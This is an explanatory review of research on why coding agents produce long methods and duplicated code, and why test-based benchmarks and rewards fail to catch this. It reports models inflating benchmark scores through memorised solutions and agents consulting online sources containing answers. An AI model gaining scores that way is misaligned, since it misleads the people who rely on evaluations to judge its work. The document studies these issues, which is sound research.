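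SlopCodeBench records both structure and correctness, so its data can show whether structure predicts correctness. The share of checkpoints at which programs passed the core tests fell from 64.6% at the start to 35.5% at the end, and the cost per checkpoint more than doubled. But erosion at one checkpoint barely correlated with the pass rate at the next (−0.02) and correlated only weakly with the next checkpoint's cost (0.17). Orlanski and colleagues tried nine versions of the erosion measure, with different thresholds and weights for length, and all of them correlated weakly with pass rates. The number of lines was a better predictor, with correlations of −0.21 with the pass rate and 0.50 with cost. Size was also the better predictor in Improta and colleagues' tests of older metrics.

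The experiment by Chapados and colleagues is stronger evidence because it changed the code's structure directly. Cutting erosion almost to zero had no detectable effect on correctness at the final checkpoint. When the agents also got feedback on their tests, the estimated effect was a loss of 1.7 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 3.6 to a gain of 0.1. They still expect simpler code to help in larger programs that agents extend for longer. SlopCodeBench has at most eight checkpoints per problem, which may be too few to show this benefit.

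## Why do language models write code this way?

No experiment has shown why language models write overlong methods or repeat code, but researchers have proposed five causes. Training on code with code smells leads models to produce code smells, though the experiments measured smells other than these two. Rewarding a model only for passing tests makes its edits larger, but nobody has measured the effect on method length or duplication. Agents often write new versions of functions that already exist, sometimes because they never found the originals, but often after reading them. The other two proposed causes, a training bias towards long answers and the risk of restructuring working code, are still conjecture.

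### Smells in the training data

A language model learns by predicting the next token in text, including a great deal of public code. If that code contains long methods and copied passages, the model may learn to write them too. Paul and colleagues found that the types of code smell common in human-written Java were also common in the models' code, with correlations close to 1. But a few very frequent types, such as indentation warnings, can produce a correlation that high by themselves. Redundancy was also among the smells that increased most over the human level, which imitation alone wouldn't explain.

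Velasco, Rodriguez-Cardenas and colleagues (2025), in *A Causal Perspective on Measuring, Explaining and Mitigating Smells in LLM-Generated Code*, studied what makes a model more likely to write a smell. Their score is the average probability that the model gives to each token of a smelly passage, given everything before it:

score = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n

*How Propense Are Large Language Models at Producing Code Smells?* (2024) introduced a score that averages the probabilities a model gives to the tokens in a code smell. Suppose `total = total * 0.9` is part of a smell, and a model gives its five tokens probabilities of 0.2, 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.4. The average is 0.6. A score of 0.5 or more counts as a tendency to write the smell. In an example from the paper, a badly chosen name scored 0.6 and a comparison between two constants scored 0.206.

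Velasco and colleagues used Pylint to find 500 examples of each of 41 smells in Python methods from popular GitHub projects. They then changed one factor at a time, using the median probability instead of the mean and adjusting for features such as code length. The table gives some of the effects they estimated.

| Factor | Comparison | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Decoding (how the model picks each token) | Five other methods against always picking the most probable token | Up 0.15 to 0.28 for stray spaces at the ends of lines, mixed for other smells |
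| Size | 7 billion parameters against 0.5 billion | Up 0.13 to 0.42 for nine of ten smells, down 0.02 for the other |
| Architecture | Three other models against CodeLlama, all with about 7 billion parameters | From −0.19 to +0.30 for functions with too many positional inputs |
| Prompt | A list of smells to avoid against no instructions | Down 0.10 to 0.52 for seven of ten smells, up 0.10 to 0.19 for three |

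The researchers conclude that architecture and prompt matter most and that model size matters little. Their figures don't support the conclusion about size, since the largest model had clearly higher scores for nine of the ten smells listed.

However, higher scores may not mean that a model writes smellier code. Except in the decoding test, the researchers scored fixed passages written by people rather than by the models. A larger model is usually better at predicting human code of any kind, so its scores would rise for clean passages too. The four models in the architecture comparison also came from different developers and had different training data, which could explain some of the differences between them.

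The study therefore doesn't test whether smelly training data causes smelly output. It also has little bearing on overlong functions or duplicate code, because it left out passages of more than 700 tokens and neither defect was among its 41 smells.

A better test is to change only the training data. In *Quality In, Quality Out*, Improta, Tufano and colleagues (2025) trained two copies of a small DeepSeek-Coder model further. One copy trained on 4.4 million Python functions, and the other on the same set without the 6% that an analyser had flagged or found to be invalid Python. Each copy then wrote its own version of the same 551,641 functions. The analyser flagged 5.85% of the first copy's functions and 2.16% of the second's, while both copies solved about half of the HumanEval problems.

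This is strong evidence that smells in the training data affect the output, but 582 of the analyser's 686 rules were about security and only 16 about maintainability. The researchers also left out long functions to save computing time. Imitation may not be the whole explanation, because the first copy often wrote `if` statements that did the same thing whether or not the condition was true, although such statements were rare in its training data.

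In *Clean Code, Better Models*, Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite functions with code smells in a training set instead of discarding the functions. Training on the rewritten set cut the smells in two models' output by 79.6% and 83.1%. About two-thirds of the smells they counted in the original set were violations of naming rules, so the improvement may have little to do with code structure.

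*Bridging Generation and Training* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 114 papers and found few studies that isolate one property of the training data in this way. To test the effect of long methods and clones, researchers could train one model on ordinary projects and another on the same projects with the long methods split and the clones merged. They would need whole projects, because a model can't learn from an isolated function how to reuse code from elsewhere.

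### Rewards for passing tests

Many models also go through reinforcement learning, in which they attempt tasks and training makes the attempts with high rewards more likely. According to Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CodeLift*, a reward for passing every test is now "a standard recipe" for training coding agents. *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs* (2026) gives the usual formula:

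reward = 1 if the program passes every test, 0 otherwise

Both versions of the order report earn a reward of 1, so training does not favor the one with the helper.

This could explain why training doesn't correct bad habits, but not why it would make them worse. That would happen only if longer code passed tests more often. It might, because an extra check or special case occasionally makes a failing program pass and otherwise doesn't affect the result. Zhu and colleagues make a similar suggestion, linking long methods to stronger models' attempts to cover every unusual case.

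The closest direct test is *PreciseCoder* (2026), which studies how models fix bugs. On one debugging benchmark, GPT-5.1-Codex passed 76% of tasks, but only 40% of the lines it edited needed to change. Reinforcement learning with test-based rewards raised models' pass rates, but it also made their edits larger and led them to edit programs that had no bug. A reward designed for precise debugging raised the share of edited lines that were necessary by 24 to 29 percentage points, without lowering the pass rate.

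Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, put small faults into the solutions to 400 programming problems, so that each had a known minimal repair. Even strong models such as GPT-5.5 often changed more than they needed to, which added cognitive complexity. Reinforcement learning could teach a model to make small repairs, so the problem seems to be the choice of reward rather than reinforcement learning itself.

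These results concern edits to short programs, and a large edit doesn't necessarily create a long method or a clone. To test the effect on structure, researchers could save copies of a model at intervals during test-only training and have each copy solve the same problems. If this kind of training causes the two defects, working programs from later copies should have longer methods and more cloned lines.

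### Training that favours long answers

Some training methods favour longer answers whatever the task. One of two examples Kadam cites is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare answers and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which ones they prefer. The language model then learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Singhal and colleagues found that the gains in reward came largely from longer responses, and traced this to the reward models.

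The second example is GRPO, a popular reinforcement learning method that compares several answers to the same problem. Its original form divides each answer's effect on training by the answer's length. Suppose two wrong answers each get a penalty of 1, but one has 100 tokens and the other has 1,000. The penalty per token is 0.01 for the short answer and 0.001 for the long one, so training discourages the long answer less. Liu and colleagues found that this bias "artificially increases response length", especially for incorrect answers.

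Among correct answers, the same division by length favours short ones, because each of their tokens is reinforced more strongly. The bias in GRPO is therefore a poor explanation for long methods in programs that pass their tests.

Neither team studied code quality. Responses include reasoning and explanation as well as code, and Kadam knows of no study that directly measures whether longer reasoning leads to longer code. Training also doesn't always make responses longer. In *Limits of Generalization in RLVR* (2025), a model learned to find the longest increasing subsequence in a list of numbers, and its responses quickly became shorter when the reward depended only on the answer.

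Many studies also find that models write shorter functions than people, which is hard to reconcile with a general bias towards length. To test the idea properly, researchers could train a model on coding problems with and without GRPO's division by length, then measure the code separately from the reasoning.

### Existing code that agents don't reuse

An agent can't call a helper it doesn't know about. If it never opens the file that contains `order_total`, it may well write a second version. *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests this with RepoReuse, a benchmark that records which functions an agent reads and which it calls.

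RepoReuse has 75 chains of five tasks, set in established Python libraries. Each task asks for a new file with three functions, and the agent's files stay in the project for later tasks. Each reference solution calls several existing functions. Some belong to the library, and the agent has to find these on its own. Others come from earlier tasks, and the instructions list and describe these and encourage the agent to reuse them. The researchers ran four models in two harnesses, for a total of 3,000 task runs.

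Agents fail to reuse existing code partly because they don't find it. Depending on the model and harness, they read 35% to 61% of the relevant library functions and called 49% to 76% of the relevant functions. An agent can call a function without reading its source, for instance by copying a call from elsewhere, but agents were more likely to call the functions they had read.

But reading much less of the library had little effect on how much of it agents reused. Between the first task and the fifth, the average share of relevant library functions that agents read fell from 83.6% to 35.4%, while the share they called fell only from 64.5% to 61.2%.

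A failure to search is even less likely to explain why agents don't reuse functions they wrote themselves. Agents read at least 98.9% of the relevant functions but called only 67% to 86% of them. In one chain, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash wrote a function that subtracts each group's average from the numbers in that group. On the next task, it read this function, then wrote the same logic again. Its code passed all ten tests but took 262 lines to do what the reference solution did in 68.

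Ma and colleagues also varied what they told one model, Qwen3.7-plus, about its earlier functions. The functions themselves were always in the project.

| Information about earlier functions | Relevant earlier functions called | Chains with a rewritten function by the fifth task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0% | 89.3% |
| A list with descriptions | 67.8% | 69.3% |
| Complete source code | 29.2% | 94.7% |

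The list more than doubled reuse, while the complete source code made no difference. But only the list came with specific encouragement to reuse the functions, which may account for part of the gap. Testing the list without that encouragement, and the source code with it, would separate the two effects.

The share of their own functions that agents called fell from 83.9% on the second task to 69.1% on the fifth, which is some evidence that agents reuse less of their code as a project grows. Across all the models, the share of chains containing a rewritten function rose from 13.8% after the first task to 50.8% after the fifth. This is weaker evidence of decline, because a chain with one rewritten function counts from then on, and a constant 13.8% chance per task would give almost the same result (1 − 0.862⁵, or 52%).

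These figures depend on the reference solutions. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the tasks to require reuse, and an agent that solved a task well without using one of the chosen functions would still count as having missed it. Even so, agents do rewrite code they have just read, and nobody yet knows why.

### The risk of restructuring

When a long method has to handle one more case, an agent can add a branch that runs only in that case. Restructuring the method first would change code that the other cases depend on, and a mistake could break tests that used to pass. If only the tests count, the extra branch is the safer choice. This could explain functions like the 117-line `find_matches_in_file`, which Orlanski and colleagues found in a program written by one of their agents.

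*Refactoring Runaway* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,691 attempts by agents, running on models from 2024 and 2025, to fix bugs or add features in Java projects. The agents refactored code in 21% of their attempts, while people did so in 37% of their solutions to the same 128 issues. People's most common refactoring was Extract Method. Agents more often used Extract Variable, which only names part of an expression.

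Attempts that refactored methods were much less likely to succeed. With controls for the model, the difficulty of the issue and the size of the change, their odds of resolving the issue were 0.22 times those of other attempts. For an attempt that would otherwise have a 30% chance of success, this means a chance of about 9%. Refactoring in general was not significantly associated with success.

The refactoring may not have caused the failures, because an agent that misunderstands an issue may be more likely both to restructure code and to fail. Refactoring here also includes changes to a method's inputs. In the researchers' main example, the agent extracted a helper, but the program failed to compile because the agent had also added an input to a method that other code needed in its original form.

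Tian and colleagues then used a language model to remove or repair refactorings it flagged as unnecessary or unsafe. The share of attempts that compiled rose from 19% to 38%, but only 2.8% of the unresolved attempts then passed all the tests. Some of this improvement might have come from any second attempt.

Newer agents may be less likely to break code when they restructure it. In the experiment by Chapados and colleagues, agents split up nearly all their complex functions with no detectable loss of correctness. Agents also restructure code when that isn't their stated aim. In *Agentic Refactoring* (2025), 36.6% of agents' refactorings were in commits whose messages didn't mention refactoring.

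Even if restructuring is risky, agents may avoid it for some other reason. Researchers could investigate this with SlopCodeBench, because its agents never see the tests. They could give half of the agents a full set of tests for the program's existing behaviour, so that those agents could catch mistakes immediately. If agents avoid restructuring because they might break something, the half with tests should restructure more.

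## Why do passing tests hide these defects?

Tests check only a program's output, and a program with overlong methods or duplicated code can still produce the right output. Pass rates could still indirectly indicate how well code is structured if models that passed more tests also wrote better-organised code, but the evidence for that is mixed. Project maintainers who reviewed agents' patches that had passed a benchmark's tests rejected many of them, partly because of the code's quality and partly because the code was wrong.

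### Same output, same score

Suppose a benchmark has inputs x₁ to xₘ and expected outputs y₁ to yₘ. A program P passes if

P(xᵢ) = yᵢ for every i

If P′ is a refactored version of a program P, then P′(x) = P(x) for every input x, so P′ passes a test exactly when P does. Adding tests catches more bugs, but no number of tests can distinguish two programs that always produce the same output.

The two versions of the order report produce the same output unless every order has a negative total. If the shop had processed only refunds, the long version would give the largest order as $0.00 and the helper version would give a negative amount. A test with only refunds would catch this difference, but it wouldn't detect that one version repeats its discount rule.

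The usual score for small programming tasks is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts passes all of a task's tests. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) gives the standard way to estimate it. A model writes n programs for a task, c of them pass, and

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the share of possible selections of k programs in which none passes. If a model writes ten programs and four pass, there are 45 ways to choose two of the ten and 15 ways to choose two of the six failures, so pass@2 is 1 − 15/45, or 0.67. The score for the whole benchmark is the average over its tasks. According to *PythonSaga* (2024), most developers of code models report pass@1, which is simply c/n.

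The formula does not depend on how a program is written. If one model writes the long order report ten times and another writes the helper version ten times, c is 10 for each, so both score 1.

For coding agents, the best-known benchmark is SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, explain how it works. Each task comes from a pull request that resolved a reported issue. The agent gets the issue and the project's code from just before the fix, and it writes a patch without seeing the tests. The benchmark then runs two sets of tests:

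1. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and should pass once the issue is fixed.
2. Pass-to-pass tests already pass on the old code and should still pass afterwards.

A patch resolves the task only if it passes both sets of tests. The benchmark's score is the resolve rate, the share of tasks the agent resolves.

Adding the shop's second discount tier, 20% off orders of $500 or more, could be a task of this kind. The fail-to-pass test would check that Cy's $600 order comes to $480, and the pass-to-pass test would be the old one with Ada and Ben. An agent could resolve the task either by adding the new tier separately to each of the three loops or by first moving the discount rule into `order_total` and then changing it once.

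The argument depends on the tests using only parts of the program that a refactoring leaves in place. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a page on how the research group runs the benchmark, warns that an agent can restructure code sensibly and still fail because it renamed a method. If the shop's tests called `order_total` directly, the long version of the report would fail, but so would an equally good refactoring that named the helper `discounted_total`, because the tests would be checking names rather than structure.

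### Every task starts with someone else's code

Most benchmarks discard a program as soon as they have scored it. The model never has to extend its own code, so its score doesn't reflect any difficulty that overlong methods or duplicated code would cause in later changes.

SWE-bench Verified uses real projects, but it has the same limitation. Django, a web framework, supplies nearly half of the tasks, so an agent works on Django's code more than 200 times. Each time, it starts from the maintainers' version, without any of its own earlier patches, so a function it copied in one task can't make the next one harder. SlopCodeBench avoids this by having agents extend their own programs.

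Most of the tasks are also too small to show how an agent would organise a program of several thousand lines. Annotators judged that 39% of them would take an experienced engineer less than 15 minutes, and the human fixes for these changed an average of five lines. Another 52% would take up to an hour, and their fixes changed an average of 14 lines. In an Amazon analysis that Brand and Denain cite, 87% of the tasks were bug fixes and only 4% were refactorings.

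### Do models that pass more tests write better code?

A model that solves problems well might also organise code well. If so, a buyer could get the best structure by choosing the model with the highest pass rate.

In *Assessing the Quality and Security of AI-Generated Code*, Sabra, Schmitt and Tyler (2025) found "no direct correlation" between pass rates and code quality. All three work for Sonar, which makes SonarQube. They had five models write Java programs for 4,442 tasks. They checked all the code with about 550 SonarQube rules but ran tests on only two of the three sets of tasks. The table is based on their totals.

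| Model | Tests passed | Lines per task | Issues per passing task | Issues per 1,000 lines | Lines per function |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 77.0% | 83 | 2.11 | 19.5 | 8.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 72.5% | 65 | 2.04 | 22.8 | 10.5 |
| GPT-4o | 69.7% | 47 | 1.77 | 26.1 | 8.6 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 61.5% | 44 | 1.89 | 26.2 | 8.7 |
| OpenCoder-8B | 60.4% | 27 | 1.45 | 32.4 | 14.4 |

Models with higher pass rates had more issues per passing task (a correlation of 0.78) but fewer per thousand lines (−0.89). The correlations have opposite signs mainly because these models wrote more code for each task. Five models are too few to establish either pattern.

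"Issues per passing task" is also a misleading name. Sabra and colleagues divided the issues in all of a model's programs, including those that failed, by the estimated number of tasks the model passed. The figure therefore doesn't show how many issues a working program has.

The last column divides total lines by the number of functions, which gives a closer measure of method length. The model with the highest pass rate had the shortest functions on average, and the one with the lowest had the longest. But an average can hide a few very long or complicated functions. SonarQube flagged 422 methods by Claude 3.7 Sonnet for high cognitive complexity and 112 by GPT-4o, although their pass rates were less than three percentage points apart.

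A month later, Sonar's *Coding Personalities of Leading LLMs* (2025) reported a "clear correlation" between benchmark scores and code complexity. Its main example was GPT-5, which had a high pass rate and wrote 490,010 lines with a total cognitive complexity of 111,133. Length explains only part of that total, since GPT-5 had about 227 points of complexity per thousand lines, compared with 128 for Claude Sonnet 4 in Sonar's earlier study. Sonar sells tools for finding such problems, so it has an interest in concluding that higher-scoring models write more complex code.

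#### A correlation of 0.075

In *Benchmarking the Titans*, Ghalandarian, Bazargani and Taromirad (2026) make the stronger claim that correctness and quality are independent. They gave 85 small C# tasks to GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Grok 3. Across the 340 solutions, the share of checks a solution passed had a correlation of only 0.075 with its quality score.

The study can't support that claim, because only 16 of the 340 solutions failed any check. When correctness varies this little, its correlation with any other measure will usually be low, even if the two are closely related.

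Correctness is one of five equal parts of the quality score, and none of the other four measures method length or duplication. GPT-4 averaged 39.5 on tasks it solved and 22.4 on the six it failed. About 10 points of that 17-point gap, which the researchers present as a collapse in quality, are marks lost for correctness.

On average, GPT-4 passed 96.4% of the checks and Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed 98.3%, but GPT-4's code had about twice the cyclomatic complexity (5.16 against 2.47). Both models solved the same tasks, so the difficulty of the problems can't explain the difference.

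#### Larger and newer comparisons

*Beyond Functional Correctness: Static Code Quality Profiling of LLM-Generated Code* (Huang, Mahmud and colleagues, 2026) analysed 65,663 Python solutions that 73 models wrote for contest problems. Programs that passed the tests tended to be longer than those that failed, but they had a higher Maintainability Index and fewer of the maintainability issues that SonarQube detects.

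Programs that pass their tests can still differ a lot in length and complexity. Claude Opus 4's correct solutions to hard problems averaged 27 lines with a complexity of 7.1, while DeepSeek-R1's averaged 42 lines with a complexity of 15.5. Some of that gap may arise because the two models solved different problems. *PreMaQ* (2026) avoids this by comparing correct solutions to the same task, and it also found substantial differences in maintainability. Pass rates didn't show which of its four models wrote the most maintainable code.

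The relationship between correctness and code quality also depends on the benchmark. When Huang, Mahmud and colleagues repeated their analysis on HumanEval with 29 of the models, models with higher pass rates more consistently had cleaner code. In *COMPASS* (2025), the correlation between correctness and quality depended on the model. It was 0.067 for Gemini 2.5 Pro's programs and 0.359 for Claude Opus 4's.

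*Beyond Correctness* (2024) counted a program as readable only if it was also correct. This may help explain why it seems to show a much closer link, with correlations above 0.85 between correctness and readability across 28 models. Suppose half of each model's programs are readable, whether or not they are correct, but one model solves 80% of the tasks and the other solves 40%. Their readability scores would be 40% and 20%, so the first model would appear to write readable code more often even though both write it equally often.

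The best evidence for a real link between capability and maintainability comes from newer models. Kadam found that the two rose together across 13 current models, in line with their lower erosion scores on SlopCodeBench. A benchmark that still separates strong models from weak ones may therefore give some idea of which model writes better-structured code, but it can't show whether a particular program is well structured, because all passing programs get the same mark.

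### What maintainers turned down

Code review by maintainers is another way to find out what tests miss. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, recruited four maintainers of projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 pull requests by agents, 265 of which had passed the benchmark's tests. Two of the maintainers worked on scikit-learn, one on the documentation tool Sphinx and one on the testing tool pytest. The agents ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.

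METR didn't tell the maintainers who had written each patch. The maintainers accepted each patch or requested changes, as they would in an ordinary review, and gave the main reason for any request. METR asked them not to penalize patches for lacking new tests, because nobody had asked the agents to write any.

Reviewers can disagree about good code, so METR also gave them 47 of the original human patches. The projects had merged all of these, but the four maintainers accepted only 68%. METR expressed the agents' results as a share of that human baseline. For example, if a model's patches pass the tests in 74% of tasks and maintainers would merge them in 34%, the adjusted merge rate is 34/68, or 50%, which is 24 percentage points below the test pass rate.

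The gap averaged 24.2 points after adjustment, with a standard error of 2.7, and 34.9 points before it. METR concludes that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the patches that pass the tests, even allowing for inconsistent reviewing.

METR also asked how close each patch was to being ready to merge. Even when it counted any patch more than 80% of the way there as a success, the agents' adjusted scores were only about half their test scores, so the result doesn't depend on treating every request for changes as a complete rejection.

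The gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Pytest had only one reviewer, so its large gap may partly reflect that person's standards. The gap seemed to grow over time across the five models, but this trend was no longer statistically significant when METR included only models that were the best available at their release.

#### Bugs as well as bad structure

Maintainers could give three main reasons for requesting changes:

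- The patch didn't fix the issue properly.
- It broke other code.
- The code quality was poor.

The first two are failures of behaviour that better tests might have caught. Only the third concerns how the code is written, so not all of the 24 points are evidence of poor structure.

The reasons changed from model to model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more patches that passed without properly fixing the issue. With Claude Opus 4, many patches that would previously have failed the tests had only quality problems. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on quality, while GPT-5 was substantially weaker on quality than the Claude models.

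METR's code quality category covers more than length and duplication. Its examples include verbose code, bad style and departures from a project's standards. A maintainer could therefore choose it for a copied function or just for a badly formatted comment, and METR doesn't report these separately. It also recorded only the main objection, so a patch with both a bug and a copied function might count only as a bug. The study shows that maintainers object to code that passes tests, but not how often they object to overlong methods or duplicated code.

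#### How far the result applies

The agents had one attempt and no chance to respond to a review. Human contributors usually revise their work after feedback, and the 47 human patches had already been through that process. METR therefore doesn't treat the result as a fair comparison of agents and people, or as proof that agents can't write acceptable patches. It expects better prompting could fix many of the quality problems.

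The review was also less realistic than a normal one because the maintainers couldn't run the project's automated checks and may have recognised some of the human patches. The five models date from 2024 and 2025, so the gap may be larger or smaller for current ones. It is still better to ask whether a maintainer would merge a patch than whether it passes the tests, and the newer benchmark FrontierCode is also meant to assess this.

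That question is hard to answer from ordinary merge records, because maintainers close pull requests for many reasons. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) examined 353 rejected pull requests by agents. Only 36% showed visible evidence of a technical failure, such as failing tests or a reviewer's comment that the change didn't work. Another 31% were rejected for workflow reasons, such as someone else having already made the change, and the reason for the remaining 33% was unclear. METR's design avoids this problem because the maintainers judged every patch and gave their reasons.

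### Flawed tests are a separate problem

Some benchmark tests are too weak and accept code that doesn't work. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites a study of three systems on SWE-bench Verified in which 7.8% of the patches that seemed to pass were wrong. *SWE-ABS* (2026) describes a way to strengthen the benchmark's tests. Of 100 agent-written patches that passed the original tests but failed the stronger ones, 47 had logic errors and 35 fixed only part of the problem. Stronger tests are the right remedy for these errors, but they would not address duplication.

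Other tests are too strict. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details of the original fix that a correct solution didn't need. In another 18.8%, they checked for features that the task description never mentioned.

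In one task, an agent must change Pylint so that its diagrams show the types written in Python code. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which doesn't appear in the task description. An agent that solves the problem with a different helper, or without one, fails as soon as the tests try to import that function. The result therefore depends on how the agent divides up its code, but the agent has to match the original author's choice even if another design is better.

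#### From 81% to 97%

OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, when the best score was 80.9%, because of flawed tests and contamination. Contamination occurs when a benchmark's problems or solutions are in a model's training data. The tasks come from public projects, and OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce details of some original fixes from memory. In one task, the tests required a setting called `edit_only` that the description didn't specify. GPT-5.2's reasoning shows that it recalled the setting from a later version of Django.

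Scores kept rising after OpenAI's decision. *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), a leaderboard from the model-testing company Vals AI, ranked Claude Opus 5 first on 1 September with 97.0%, followed by DeepSeek V4 Pro with 96.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol with 96.2%. Vals AI no longer runs the benchmark on new models because scores this close to the maximum make the models hard to compare.

Claude Opus 5 scored 97%, failing only 15 of the 500 tasks, so it must have solved at least 67 of the roughly 82 that reviewers in OpenAI's audit considered extremely difficult or impossible as written. That is hard to explain unless memory or lucky guesses played a part. The reviewers may also have overestimated how much the flaws mattered. Brand and Denain had earlier estimated that only 5% to 10% of all the tasks were faulty, while OpenAI's count implies 16%.

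OpenAI at first recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. Pass rates on its public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30% of those tasks were also broken, and OpenAI withdrew the recommendation.

Contamination could also distort research on code structure. *Do Newer Models Produce Better Patches?* (2026) evaluates the quality of patches for SWE-bench Lite, another subset of the original benchmark, and warns that a correct patch may still add duplicated logic or needless complexity. If a model has memorised the human fix, it may copy the fix's structure too. Its patches would then look better organised than the code it writes for projects outside its training data.

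## Can a benchmark score code quality as well as correctness?

A benchmark can score both code quality and correctness, but the best-known one that does, FrontierCode, doesn't show how much of a model's result is due to overlong methods or duplicated code. Benchmark designers can measure quality in four main ways. They can have project maintainers write down what they would require of a patch, calculate static metrics, have a language model judge the code, or change a program's requirements and test an updated version.

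Static metrics are the easiest to compute, but most of them provide little information beyond a line count, and a model can score well on them without improving its code. Kadam's review found that techniques aimed at a single automated measure tend to exploit its weaknesses. Some produced fixes that passed an analyser but did not satisfy human reviewers, and some trained models to write trivial code. Only 70 of the 628 studies in the review measured any aspect of quality besides the one they targeted, so most would have missed such side effects.

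### Standards written by maintainers

METR had maintainers review each patch by hand, which someone would have to repeat for every new model. For FrontierCode, maintainers write down their standards once, and software applies them to any number of patches. The benchmark comes from Cognition, a company that sells a coding agent called Devin. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, describe the first version, which has 150 tasks from 36 open-source projects. It works in five steps:

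1. A maintainer chooses a task from their own project and writes a short description of it. More than 20 maintainers took part, and each spent over 40 hours per task.
2. The maintainer writes a rubric, which is a list of criteria with weights. Some criteria are blockers, meaning that the maintainer would refuse to merge a patch that failed them. These include correctness, but can also include speed or a limit on unrelated changes. The other criteria cover matters such as style and readability.
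3. An agent gets the description, the code and the project's rules for tests, formatting and style, and writes a patch.
4. Tests, shell commands and a language model check the patch against the rubric.
5. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero. Any other patch earns the weight of the criteria it meets.

As a formula,

score = 0 if the patch fails a blocker, otherwise (weight of criteria met) / (weight of all criteria)

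Suppose the task is to add the shop's second discount tier. The rubric gives correct totals a weight of 6, a new test 2, and keeping the discount rule in one place 2. Only correct totals are a blocker. A patch that gets the totals right and includes a good test, but adds the tier separately to all three loops, scores 0.8. If the maintainer had also made keeping the rule in one place a blocker, the same patch would score 0.

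FrontierCode also addresses tests that require a particular function name. A tool called mutagent uses a language model to adapt the tests or the application code to the agent's choices, so an agent shouldn't fail for naming a helper `discounted_total` instead of `order_total`. Another check runs the agent's own tests on the original code and requires them to fail, because a test that passes before the fix can't show that the fix works.

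#### Two patches with the same output

A rubric can distinguish programs that no test of their current output could tell apart. For example, one task in the C++ project jsonschema requires the agent to create a helper called `LOG_WARNING()` and use it for every warning. The helper adds the prefix "warning:" and prints to the standard error stream, which C++ programs can also write to directly with `std::cerr`.

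Some warnings span several lines. The maintainer wants the whole message to go through the helper, but Claude Opus 4.8 consistently sent only the first line through it and the rest straight to `std::cerr`. Both versions print the same text today, but if someone later changed the helper to write to a file, Opus 4.8's version would write only the first line to the file and still print the rest to the screen.

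This resembles the missed copy of the discount rule, because a decision that belongs in one helper is repeated wherever a long warning appears. The maintainer marked correct use of the helper as a blocker, so Opus 4.8's patch scores zero.

A rubric can also be wrong, so each task's author looks first for a faulty patch that passes, then for a good but unusual patch that fails. The author also writes four solutions of differing quality to check that their scores spread out properly. A Cognition researcher reviews the task.

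Lu and colleagues report an 81% improvement from this work, but they describe it inconsistently. In one place it is a reduction in wrongly accepted patches compared with SWE-bench Pro, and in another a reduction in all grading errors compared with "other leading benchmarks".

#### How much of the rubric concerns length or duplication?

Lu and colleagues don't say what share of the criteria concern method length or duplication. The code-quality criteria cover project conventions, design patterns and readability, so a maintainer could use them to penalise either defect. Other criteria limit the number of changed lines, the net growth in lines or the number of files a patch touches. These discourage large patches, but a short patch can still add a copied function or another branch to a long method.

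Limits on patch size can discourage useful refactoring. Adding the new discount tier to all three loops of the long order report takes six new lines and three edited ones. Moving the discount rule into `order_total` first means rewriting most of the program. A limit of 15 changed lines would allow the first patch and reject the second. Maintainers often have good reasons to want small patches, but a benchmark that enforces such a limit can't fully reward an agent for cleaning up old duplication.

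A FrontierCode score combines correctness and quality, so it can hide differences between models. If one model clears the blockers on 55% of tasks and averages 90% on those tasks, it scores 49.5%. A model that clears them on 75% of tasks but averages only 66% gets the same score. Cognition also publishes the share of tasks on which a model clears every blocker, which would distinguish these two models. That share isn't a pure measure of correctness either, because some blockers concern design.

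### FrontierCode scores from June to November 2026

Cognition reported results for the first version on three nested sets of tasks. It ran each model five times per task at every available reasoning effort level, then reported the results from the level with the best average.

| Set | Tasks | Claude Opus 4.8 | Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond | The 50 hardest | 13.4% | 3.8% |
| Main | The 100 hardest | 34.3% | 16% |
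| Extended | All 150 | 51.8% | 37% |

Opus 4.8 had the best score on all three sets in June 2026. It scored 13.4% on Diamond, but its scores imply an average of about 87% on the 50 easiest tasks, if all tasks count equally and the best effort level was the same for each set. The Diamond score therefore doesn't mean that it rarely wrote acceptable code.

The numbers of tasks in Main and Extended did not change in version 1.1. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, a run now scores zero if Cognition flags it for consulting online sources that contain the solution. The models run in different harnesses, including Claude Code, Codex and Devin, so some of the difference between two scores may come from the software around the model.

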